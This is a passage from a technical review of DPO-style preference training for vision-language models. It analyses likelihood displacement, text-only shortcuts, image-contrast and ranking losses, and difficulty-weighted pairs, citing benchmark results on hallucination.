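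They trained InternVL3-Instruct at 8 and 14 billion parameters for one epoch on about 320,000 pairs from a proprietary dataset. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses. The VLM wrote the rejected ones, either from the image alone or by continuing the opening of a chosen response, with or without the image. Other pairs came from questions whose answers a program could check, such as multiple-choice questions, and from responses that did or did not follow formatting instructions. The vision encoder stayed frozen.

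| Method | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| DPO-Shift ($f = 0.95$) | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

ACPO scored more than 2 points higher than DPO at both sizes, mostly because it avoided DPO's decline. It gained only 0.74 and 0.52 points over the original models. On the 14B model, DPO-Shift, which uses a constant factor, did almost as well. ACPO made a larger difference on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, where the 14B model scored 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO. When Huang and colleagues fixed $\hat\alpha$ at 1, the POPE score returned to 86.89, but this repeats the main comparison because ACPO is then the same as DPO.

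The reward curves do not show a collapse by Razin and colleagues' definition. Under DPO, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses rose early in training, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near $+2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this means their log-probability ended about 20 higher, on average, than under the reference model. Each token in a 200-token response would be roughly 10 percent more probable. The rejected reward ended near $-25$. Under ACPO, the chosen and rejected rewards ended at about $+10$ and $-20$.

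The average could hide losses in some pairs or on particular words. A response can become more likely overall because the model has learned its style, even as the words that name objects in the image become less likely. Huang and colleagues' explanation depends on such words, but their curves cover whole responses. At a margin of 27, the average at the end of DPO training, the gradient factor for a pair is about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, so any continued push on rejected responses has to come from pairs with much smaller margins.

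The IPO results are also difficult to explain on this view. IPO's chosen reward hardly moved from zero and finished below DPO's, yet the 14B model scored higher on POPE with IPO than with DPO, while the 8B model scored lower. Across these methods, a higher chosen reward doesn't consistently accompany a better POPE score.

Huang and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that control how much a model draws on each part of its input. In one case study, the DPO model's attention spread away from the image towards earlier text, while the ACPO model's stayed on the main subjects. Averaged across generation steps, the ACPO model gave image tokens 4.66 percent more attention, with a peak difference of 13.9 percent. These figures compare ACPO with DPO, so they don't establish that DPO reduced attention to the image below its original level. They also don't show what caused the difference,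 because the two models write different text, which can change where attention goes. A high weight on an image token also doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

Showing that a drop in the probability of correct visual words causes the errors would require an intervention. Researchers could hold that probability at its original level during DPO, leave the rest of the loss unchanged, and check whether the errors disappear. They could also track POPE accuracy and the chosen reward to see whether both start to fall at the same time. Even then, the ACPO data would be a poor test of near-identical responses, because GPT-4o wrote one side of each description pair and the VLM wrote the other, so the wording may differ considerably.

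The results for the 2-billion-parameter VLM in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* showed that DPO does not always lower such scores. However, that training was mild, with the loss falling only from 0.69 to between 0.64 and 0.68.

### Displacement in video models

Signs of displacement are clearer in video models. In *LEANPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train the video model LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and compared it with the text-only Llama3-8B-Instruct. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses fell in both models, but more steeply in the video model. Its implicit rewards for chosen responses also declined, whereas DPO's chosen rewards in the ACPO study stayed positive. Wang and colleagues attribute the steeper fall to the complexity and redundancy of video. Their comparison can't confirm this, since the two models also differ in their language model and training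 data.

Their method, LeanPO, removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

LeanPO also changes the data. The VLM generates the chosen response given the correct answer as a hint, and then revises it. It generates the rejected response from an altered version of the video, without the hint. Wang and colleagues report steadier reward curves for LeanPO than for DPO, but the two rewards are on different scales. If the log-probability of a 200-token response falls by 20, DPO's reward changes by $20\beta$ and LeanPO's by only $0.1\beta$.

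Benchmark results better separate the effects of the loss from those of the data. Video-MME consists of multiple-choice questions, and DREAM-1K tests detailed descriptions. The existing pairs come from LLaVA-Hound, a public video dataset. SimPO is another loss that uses average log-probability without a reference model.

| Training | Pairs | Video-MME | DREAM-1K (F1) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 38.8 | 23.3 |
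| DPO | LLaVA-Hound | 41.4 | 19.0 |
| SimPO | LLaVA-Hound | 39.6 | 26.1 |
| DPO | LeanPO's own | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| SimPO | LeanPO's own | 42.6 | 26.1 |
| LeanPO | LeanPO's own | 43.6 | 26.5 |

Training with DPO on the LLaVA-Hound pairs made the model better at choosing among given answers but worse at writing descriptions. Displacement could explain this, because a multiple-choice question only requires the right answer to be more likely than the others, while a free description also depends on the absolute likelihood of accurate text. Changing either the loss or the pairs removed the decline. On LeanPO's data, DPO came within 0.2 points of LeanPO on descriptions, so the new reward was not needed to avoid the decline. The new pairs differ in authorship and accuracy as well as in how similar the responses are, so the table does not show that similarity was the cause.

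The near-identical SIMA pairs are not a clear case of displacement either, because displacement occurs while the margin widens, and models trained on SIMA seem to have barely learned to tell the responses apart. RLHF-V's minimal corrections reduced hallucinations even with ordinary DPO, so pairs that share most of their text don't necessarily make a VLM less accurate. Researchers could use such data to check the theory's more specific prediction that correct words after each correction should lose probability, while those before it should change little.

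## The view that models learn the preference without the image

On this view, DPO training strengthens a VLM's preferences between texts but does little to improve its use of the image. The photograph determines whether "A red bus is at the stop" is the better response, but the model can often predict which response was labelled as preferred from the question and the two responses alone. The DPO loss then falls just as far as if the model had used the image.

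### How text alone can lower the loss

Suppose a photograph shows a banana. The chosen response is "The banana is yellow" and the rejected response is "The banana is purple". The false detail is also the less plausible one, so anyone could pick the right answer without seeing the photograph.

The DPO margin measures change since the reference model, so it isn't enough that the reference model already finds yellow more plausible. Training has to widen the gap, but it can do so by making purple bananas less likely whatever the image shows. Let $\ell$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, either with the image ($\ell_{\mathrm{img}}$) or without it ($\ell_{\mathrm{txt}}$). The effect of the image is $g = \ell_{\mathrm{img}} - \ell_{\mathrm{txt}}$, and the margin becomes

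$$m = \beta\,(\Delta \ell_{\mathrm{txt}} + \Delta g)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change since the reference model. The loss depends only on the sum, so a stronger text-only preference lowers it as much as an equal gain from better use of the image.

Lowering the loss through text alone also weakens the pressure to learn from the image. In an invented dataset, the more plausible response is the chosen one in 90 percent of pairs. Without using the image, a model can reach a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ on these pairs and $-2.2$ on the rest, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.325. For the 90 percent, the factor that sets each pair's influence on training drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The other pairs, such as one whose image really shows a purple banana, still push the model towards using the image, and the loss can't get much lower unless the model gets them right. Ignoring the image is therefore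 not optimal under DPO, but most of the early progress may not require the image.

If the rejected responses are a VLM's own hallucinations, the false detail is often the more plausible one, such as chairs around a dining table. The model can still learn the preference from text alone by mentioning chairs less often in general. It would then invent fewer chairs but also miss more real ones.

### Training with the images removed

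In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much the images contribute by removing them. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of responses from 12 VLMs, once with the images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the model trained with them, or slightly better.

The model trained without images had only a small gain to match. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose slightly, from 43.0 to 44.3 percent. The comparison also covers only one model and one small benchmark. It suggests that the images added little to the gain, but it can't show which textual cue the model used instead. Removing the images leaves every difference in length and style in place, so a model that had learned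 wording would produce the same result.

Adding more preference pairs did not improve DPO's results on MMHal-Bench. The model may have kept learning the same text-only preferences, but noisy labels could also explain the result.

### A loss that compares images

To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues add a loss that keeps the response fixed and changes the image. Let $v_w$ be the original image, $v_l$ a less suitable one and $q$ the question:

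$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v_w,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v_l,q)}\right)$$

If training makes "The banana is yellow" more likely by the same factor for both images, the two changes cancel and this loss stays at 0.693. To lower the loss, the model has to respond differently to the two images. By default, the less suitable image is a random crop of up to 20 percent of the original.

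They also add an anchor term, which is meant to prevent likelihood displacement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AncPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v_w,q)} - \delta\right)$$

The default is $\delta = 0$. The full method, mDPO, adds these two losses to ordinary DPO with equal weight. The table shows what each part contributed for Bunny.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response level |
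|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image contrast | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The anchor, which raises the probability of the chosen response without comparing images, helped little by itself. The image contrast is therefore less likely to work merely by making the chosen response more probable. Together, the two additions gained 0.68 points over DPO, more than the sum of their separate gains (0.30). A possible reason is that the image contrast, like DPO, constrains only a difference. Training can satisfy it while making the response somewhat less likely for the original image, as long as the response becomes much less likely for the cropped one. The anchor discourages that drop for the original image.

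About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from twelve questions with a false premise about the image. The average score on these was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Answering them correctly requires the model to detect that the premise conflicts with the image, so the pattern supports the explanation. But twelve questions is a small sample, and mDPO scored lower than the untrained model on questions about object attributes (3.08 versus 3.92).

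The gains were smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose MMHal-Bench score was 2.19 before training, 2.14 after DPO and 2.39 after mDPO. Human evaluators judged Bunny's answers after mDPO to be at least as good as its answers after DPO on 89 percent of the questions.

### Preferences with and without the image

Removing the images from training shows only how the final model performs. *V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined the preferences directly by measuring the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated responses, once with the image and again with zeros in place of the image vectors.

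Before preference training, the distribution of gaps had the same shape with and without the image. Xie and colleagues conclude that the language prior dominated the model's preferences. The shapes alone don't prove this, because two distributions can look alike even if the image changes the gap for many individual pairs.

The shift during training is more informative. Under ordinary DPO, the text-only gap moved by 7.58, even though the training pairs included images. At $\beta = 0.1$, this shift adds about 0.76 to the margin. This is direct evidence that DPO changes text-only preferences in a VLM, but it doesn't show that the model stopped using images. DPO still moved the gap by 9.37 on pairs with one response and two different images, which can't be told apart by text alone.

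Xie and colleagues' method, vision-guided DPO (V-DPO), adds a term to the penalised objective that rewards the model for giving different probabilities with and without the image:

$$+\;\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid v,q)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid q)\big)$$

In the notation used above, the resulting margin is

$$m_{\mathrm{V}} = \beta\big(\gamma\,\ell_{\mathrm{img}} + (1-\gamma)\,\ell_{\mathrm{txt}} - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

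where $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-probability gap with the image. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. Training treats the added part as a constant, so each pair pushes the model in the same direction as before, but with a different strength. Suppose $\gamma = 0$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0$. If the text alone favours the chosen response by 4, the pair's strength is 0.40. If it favours the rejected response by 4, the strength is 0.60. V-DPO thus gives more weight to pairs for which the language prior points the wrong way.

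V-DPO reduced the text-only shift to 6.35 and raised the shift on pairs of images to 11.01. Its effect on hallucinations depended on the training data. Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V and, separately, on 5,000 synthetic pairs. The synthetic set includes image contrasts in which a generative model has replaced an ordinary object with an unexpected one. After training on the human-corrected pairs, 27.3 percent of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucinated object under both DPO and V-DPO. With the synthetic pairs, V-DPO lowered the share from 33.6 to 30.8 percent.

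On HallusionBench, which tests whether visual illusions and misleading background knowledge cause models to make mistakes, the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of loss. The share of questions answered correctly across different images was 13.2 percent before training. DPO raised it to 16.7 percent with the human-corrected pairs and 22.0 percent with the synthetic pairs. With the synthetic pairs, V-DPO scored only 0.2 points higher than DPO.

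### Pairs that text alone cannot rank

A dataset can also rule out text-only preferences by design. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, did this for multiple-choice questions about whether one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. They had found that a VLM could choose correctly between "left" and "right", then fail on the same image once "behind" was also an option. They selected 55 extreme cases from seven models, in which accuracy was perfect with two options and fell by at least 80 percentage points when they added a third.

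A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could recover the correct spatial relation for almost every error (99.8 percent on average). With a blank image, the classifier did worse than chance. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points on average when the added option was an unrelated word such as "violin", compared with 97.8 points for a spatial word. The added word therefore seems to have overridden visual information that the model still had.

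To correct this, Ma and colleagues made preference pairs from computer-generated scenes with a torus and a pyramid. Each scene has four images, one for each relation. If the options are "left" and "right", one image produces a pair that prefers "left" to "right", and another produces the reverse. They do this for every relation in a set of options, with the same question and the same order of answers, so that

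$$N^+(d) = N^-(d) \quad \text{for every relation } d$$

where $N^+$ counts how often $d$ is the chosen answer and $N^-$ how often it is the rejected one.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of "left" by the same amount for every image. The margin widens for the image in which "left" is correct and shrinks by the same amount for the one in which "right" is correct. Any change that doesn't depend on the image produces margins that add up to zero. Because the DPO loss is convex, the average loss can't fall below its starting value of 0.693 unless the preference changes with the image. The responses are single answer letters, so there are no differences in length or style to exploit.

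Ma and colleagues trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. In the 55 selected cases, accuracy with three options rose from 2.2 to 91.7 percent. An image counted as correct only if the model chose the right relation for every order of the answers. Accuracy also improved on other images. Across nine models and six datasets, accuracy with all four options rose from 27.8 to 62.1 percent.

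They also tried ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of the correct letter and uses no rejected response. For six of the seven models, its accuracy with three options was within 3.8 points of DPO's, and slightly higher for two of them. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 39.0 percent with supervised training and 84.6 percent with DPO, but only three of the cases came from that model.

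The result suggests that the balanced data accounted for most of the effect and that the preference objective was largely unnecessary. Supervised training can't solve these data from text alone either, because without the image it can only spread probability evenly over the options. The result also counts against the idea that DPO inherently tends to ignore images, since DPO does learn from the image when text can't lower the loss.

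How far this applies to free descriptions is uncertain. The models already represented the correct relation internally, but they may not represent a small detail in a crowded photograph. General image captioning barely changed after the repair, and Ma and colleagues caution that their account of the mechanism does not transfer directly to open-ended answers.

### When the rejected image gives itself away

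When the objective compares images, a model gains nothing from preferences based on text alone, but it may easily recognise a damaged image as damaged. Suppose mDPO crops the bus photograph to a patch of road. The model can widen the margin by making any full description less likely when an image looks like a close-up, without checking whether the bus is red. Kim and Yoon (2026) make this objection to methods that use cropped or noisy images in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*.

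Some evidence for this view comes from mDPO. When Wang and colleagues replaced the crops with random images, Bunny's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0 to 40.7 percent. They suggest that random images are too easy to tell apart from the original. Larger crops, of 20 to 50 percent, gave a rate of 33.7 percent.

Kim and Yoon's comparison supports the objection less. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and an image contrast, varying only the type of rejected image. Their closely matched images look similar overall but differ in a detail, such as the number of flowers.

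| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closely matched | 2.44 | 50.0% | 81.7% |
| Crop | 2.42 | 50.0% | 81.4% |
| Added noise | 2.39 | 51.5% | 80.8% |
| Black | 2.39 | 52.5% | 81.2% |
| Random | 2.35 | 53.3% | 80.9% |

The order roughly fits the objection, but matched images beat crops by only about two points in total across the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. Even a black image, which a model can recognise without understanding the scene, was only 0.05 points per question behind. Ordinary DPO on the same data scored 2.42 with no image contrast, so none of the five variants made much difference to this score. Easily recognised images may do little harm, or this form of image contrast may be too weak for the choice of image to matter.

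### Matched images and ranked lists

Kim and Yoon's full method, joint multimodal preference optimisation (JoMPO), goes beyond replacing the rejected image. They searched about 17 million images for pairs that CLIP, an image encoder trained with captions, considers nearly identical but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, considers different. GPT-4o then wrote a suitable response for each image. For images $v_1$ and $v_2$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is

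$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JoMPO}} ={}& \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(v_1;\, y_1 \succ y_2) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(v_2;\, y_2 \succ y_1) \\ &+ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}(y_1;\, v_1, \varnothing, v_2) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}(y_2;\, v_2, \varnothing, v_1)\end{aligned}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that there is no image. The ranking loss favours the matching image over no image, and no image over the wrong one. For a list of $K$ images in the desired order, it is

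$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = -\log\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{S_j}}$$

where $S_k$ is the implicit reward of the fixed response with image $k$. With only two images, this reduces to mDPO's image contrast.

JoMPO balances ordinary sentences in the way that Ma and colleagues balance spatial pairs. "There are two flowers" is chosen for one photograph and rejected for the other, so a model gains nothing by preferring either sentence regardless of the image. Both photographs are undamaged, and each is the right image for one of the sentences, so the model can't infer the answer from image quality. It can still easily recognise the condition with no image.

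In an ablation, the full method scored 2.77 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 2.61 without the ranking, 2.55 without the symmetry and 2.36 without both. Since matched images alone had barely helped, the gain seems to come from how JoMPO uses them, though the four-part loss also gives the model more comparisons per example. After JoMPO training, accuracy rose from 59.3 to 62.3 percent on MMVP, a test of fine visual details, but fell from 68.5 to 63.7 percent on ScienceQA, where many questions need no image.

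*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) uses a longer list of images but doesn't need matched photographs. An object detector finds an important object mentioned in the text, and a mask hides progressively more of it. With five images, the mask covers 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the object's bounding box. The same ranking loss trains the model to give the description a lower probability as more of the object is hidden. Training also includes ordinary DPO and mDPO's anchor.

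Idefics2-8B rarely hallucinated to begin with, and its Object HalBench rate before training was 6.3 percent. Training with lists of three, four and five images gave rates of 7.3, 6.7 and 5.3 percent, so only the longest list improved on it. LPOI also draws a red circle around the masked area, so a model could learn to rank the images by the circle or the size of the mask instead of recognising the missing object. Removing the circle made the results slightly worse, but this doesn't rule out a shortcut based on the mask.

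Using several types of rejected image could make any single visual cue less useful. Multi-negative DPO may prevent shortcuts in this way if its negative images differ enough from one another, but five crops might all share the same cue.

The next table compares response-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the three studies that tested image contrasts on this benchmark. The cropped-image method is mDPO in the first two rows and DPO with an image contrast in the third.

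| Study and training pairs | Before training | DPO | With cropped images | Study's own list method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues, 10,000 from Silkie | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% | – |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues, 10,000 from Silkie | 49.7% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Kim and Yoon, 5,000 matched pairs | 55.7% | 28.3% | 26.0% | 12.3% |

Cropped images improved results a lot on Silkie but only slightly on Kim and Yoon's data. Ordinary DPO on Kim and Yoon's data already did better than mDPO on Silkie. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different training settings and Kim and Yoon began with supervised fine-tuning. Still, an image contrast may help less when the two responses already differ in a specific visual detail. DPO's improvement on the matched pairs may also partly reflect the model listing fewer objects, because the share of false object mentions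 fell only from 15.9 to 14.6 percent, compared with a fall to 6.9 percent with JoMPO.

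## How alike the two responses should be

If a VLM learns differences in wording instead of fact, the two responses in a pair should be identical except for the factual detail. Yu and colleagues came close to this with human corrections, and Wadhawan and colleagues with VaPR. But developers should use less similar responses if near-identical text makes training suppress correct words, as Razin and colleagues did when they filtered pairs by CHES score. The studies measure different kinds of similarity, so the two recommendations don't necessarily conflict.

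### Wording, factual quality and internal representation

- Likeness in wording is how few words must change to turn one response into the other.
- Likeness in factual quality is how close the responses are in the number and seriousness of their errors.
- Likeness in internal representation is how similar the model's hidden embeddings, or the gradients they produce, are for the two responses.

Two responses can be worded almost identically but differ in accuracy, as with "A red bus is at the stop" and "A blue bus is at the stop". They can also be worded differently and be equally accurate, as with "A red bus is at the stop" and "At the stop there is a bus, and it is red". The similarity of their internal representations depends on the model as well as the text, so nobody can judge it by reading the pair. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance is not a substitute for measuring it.

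### Easy and hard pairs in DA-DPO

Qiu and colleagues automatically estimated the factual quality of responses in BPO, a public dataset of 180,000 pairs, using two scores. The rejected responses in BPO come from a VLM given a degraded image or from a language model that inserted errors. The first score, computed with CLIP, measures how well a response matches the image. The second is the log-probability that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned to the response before preference training. Under each score, a pair counts as easy if the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one.

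The gap can be negative, so the responses in a hard pair can be quite different. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the chosen response the higher log-probability in only 64 percent of the BPO pairs. The gap is negative for the other 36 percent, so the hardest quarter by this measure should consist entirely of pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Two nearly identical responses have a gap close to zero, which would usually place them in the second-hardest quarter. The two scores also correlate only weakly. On captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B ranked 50.5 percent of pairs correctly, about as well as chance, and a large version of CLIP ranked 89.5 percent correctly. On general questions about images, LLaVA ranked 84.8 percent correctly and CLIP 58.8 percent.

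Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90 percent of the data and divided the remaining 10 percent into four equal groups by difficulty. Under DPO, the implicit reward rose more for easy groups than for hard ones, with little difference across three random seeds. The reward gap between the easiest and hardest groups, integrated over the whole run, was smaller with their method, difficulty-aware DPO (DA-DPO), because the rewards of the easy groups grew more slowly.

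Without a measure of quality, the curves show that the model learns hard pairs more slowly, but not that it over-optimises on easy ones. A growing gap is also expected in healthy training, because a pair that differs in many words or contains several obvious errors gives the model more ways to widen the margin. The rewards come from held-out pairs, so their rise on easy pairs is not a sign of ordinary overfitting either.

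### Which pairs the scaling favours

DA-DPO multiplies the margin of each pair by its own factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DA}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(b\,m)\big], \qquad b = 1 + w_c\,\hat c + w_m\,\hat m$$

Here $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin. The numbers $\hat c$ and $\hat m$ are the CLIP gap and the log-probability gap, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_m$ add up to 1. The factor $b$ therefore ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest.

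Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving easy pairs less weight, but that holds only after the margin has grown. The strength with which a pair pushes on its margin is $b\,\sigma(-bm)$:

| Margin $m$ | Hardest pair ($b=1$) | Easiest pair ($b=2$) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

At the start of training, the easiest pair has twice the influence of the hardest. Their influence is equal when $2/(1+e^{2m}) = 1/(1+e^{m})$, which gives $e^m = 1+\sqrt2$ and $m \approx 0.88$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the value in the main DA-DPO experiments, the odds between the two responses must change by a factor of about 82 to reach this point.

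Beyond that point, the factor restrains easy pairs. With $b=2$, a pair reaches a given loss at half the margin, so there is less push to widen the margin further. This fits the slower reward growth in the easy groups. To give easy pairs less influence throughout training, a developer could multiply their loss by a number below 1, outside the logarithm, which would weaken the push at every margin.

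In *DAMA*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had already reported that the reward gap grows on easy pairs and stagnates on hard ones. They also give easy pairs a larger $\beta$, so the same reversal applies. To measure difficulty, they split both responses into short statements, score each statement with CLIP, and turn the scores into shares that add up to 1 across both responses. The difficulty measure is the chosen response's total share minus the rejected response's. If a chosen response contains six statements, a rejected one contains four, and all ten have the same CLIP score, the difference is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The chosen response's extra statements, a surface difference, make the pair look easier than a tie, although the measure is meant to capture factual quality.

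### What DA-DPO changed on benchmarks

Qiu and colleagues compared DPO and DA-DPO on three VLMs. GQA has questions about everyday scenes, and SEED-Bench has 14,000 multiple-choice questions about general visual understanding. The hallucination columns give the percentage of responses with a hallucinated object.

| Model | Training | AMBER | Object HalBench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
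| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 36.4 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| | DPO | 35.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| | DA-DPO | 28.0 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 33.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| | DPO | 45.7 | 39.0 | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| | DA-DPO | 32.2 | 37.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 70.4 | 41.3 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| | DPO | 59.0 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 51.8 | 28.0 | 59.2 | 75.6 |

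The fall in SEED-Bench scores under DPO is better evidence of over-optimisation than the reward curves, because general ability got worse while the model learned its preferences. But it doesn't show that easy pairs caused this. DA-DPO avoided much of the decline and reduced hallucinations more than DPO did in all three models.

Part of this advantage comes from a larger $\beta$. The DPO result for LLaVA-1.5-7B uses $\beta = 0.1$, whereas DA-DPO multiplies 0.2 by a factor between 1 and 2. If the rescaled gaps average about one half, its typical value is 0.3. That DPO model is also the one released with the BPO data, so other training details may differ. Qiu and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$:

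| Training | $\beta$ after scaling | AMBER | Object HalBench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 0.1 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 30.0 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 29.4 | 45.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 0.4 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DA-DPO | 0.1–0.2 | 32.5 | 40.4 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DA-DPO | 0.2–0.4 | 28.0 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| DA-DPO | 0.3–0.6 | 25.8 | 38.6 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
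| DA-DPO | 0.4–0.8 | 28.4 | 41.6 | 58.4 | 62.2 |

DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ closes most of the gap on AMBER (29.4 versus 28.0) and some of the gap on GQA. On Object HalBench and SEED-Bench, DA-DPO is better at every setting, so a larger $\beta$ can't explain the whole effect.

The SEED-Bench advantage is fragile, however. When Qiu and colleagues replaced only CLIP with a larger version, DA-DPO's score fell from 64.8 to 56.2, slightly below DPO's. When they also replaced LLaVA-1.5-7B, the second scorer, the score rose to 65.5. They report the spread across three seeds for the reward curves but not for the benchmark scores, so some of these changes could be noise.

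Removing easy pairs tests the explanation more directly, since a model can't over-optimise on pairs it never sees. When Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest 10, 25 or 50 percent of pairs, SEED-Bench scores were between 50.3 and 52.2, no better than with the full data. The Object HalBench rate improved from 43.3 percent to 39.0 and 38.3 with the two smaller cuts, but was 42.7 when half the pairs were removed. Qiu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the loss of useful data along with the easy pairs. If so, the easy pairs were not purely harmful.

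They then trained a separate DPO model on each quarter of the data. The table gives Object HalBench rates.

| Difficulty measure | Hardest quarter | Second | Third | Easiest quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 41.3 | 43.0 | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA log-probability | 46.7 | 42.3 | 48.3 | 46.3 |

Hard pairs produced better models on this benchmark when difficulty was measured with CLIP. There was no clear trend when it was measured with log-probability, and on AMBER the hardest quarter by that measure gave the worst result of the four (35.4 percent, against 30.5 to 32.4). Qiu and colleagues suspect that the hardest quarter contains wrong labels, such as rejected answers that are actually correct.

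### Discarding ties in object hallucination

*CHAIR-DPO*, the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, seems to take the opposite approach by removing pairs of similar quality. The VLM answers each prompt twice, an object detector lists what is in the image, and the answer with the lower CHAIR score becomes the chosen response. The filter removes only pairs with equal scores, so a pair with scores of 20 and 21 percent stays in the dataset. It still removed nearly 90 percent of the data, leaving 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B.

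The ablation compares training with and without the tied pairs, which otherwise receive a random label. The figures are AMBER percentages.

| Model and $\beta$ | Hallucinated responses, with ties | Without ties | Coverage, with ties | Without ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.5 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 50.1 | 48.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.2 | 17.2 | 14.7 | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, 0.5 | 20.1 | 17.1 | 51.5 | 50.7 |
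| LLaVA-MORE-8B, 0.2 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 49.7 |

Removing ties lowered both hallucination and coverage of the objects in the image in every row. On Object HalBench, removing them made almost no difference for either model at $\beta = 0.5$, but helped at 0.2. Training with the ties included still reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER rate from 35.0 percent to 22.8 percent or less, so random labels on most of the data did not prevent learning.

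The DPO loss suggests why. If either response in a tie is equally likely to receive the "chosen" label, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{m})$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. On average, ties pull the margin back towards zero and slow training down. The ties that Moya and colleagues added on purpose really were equally good. By CHAIR, however, the red-bus and blue-bus sentences are also a tie, and a random label on this pair teaches the model that the colour doesn't matter.

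The filter therefore removes some harmful training signals, but it also removes the kind of pair that RLHF-V and VaPR use to correct colours. The ablation shows that pairs without a usable label are of little use. It can't show whether pairs with a small but real factual difference are useful, because both versions of the data contain them.

### Losses on the words that differ

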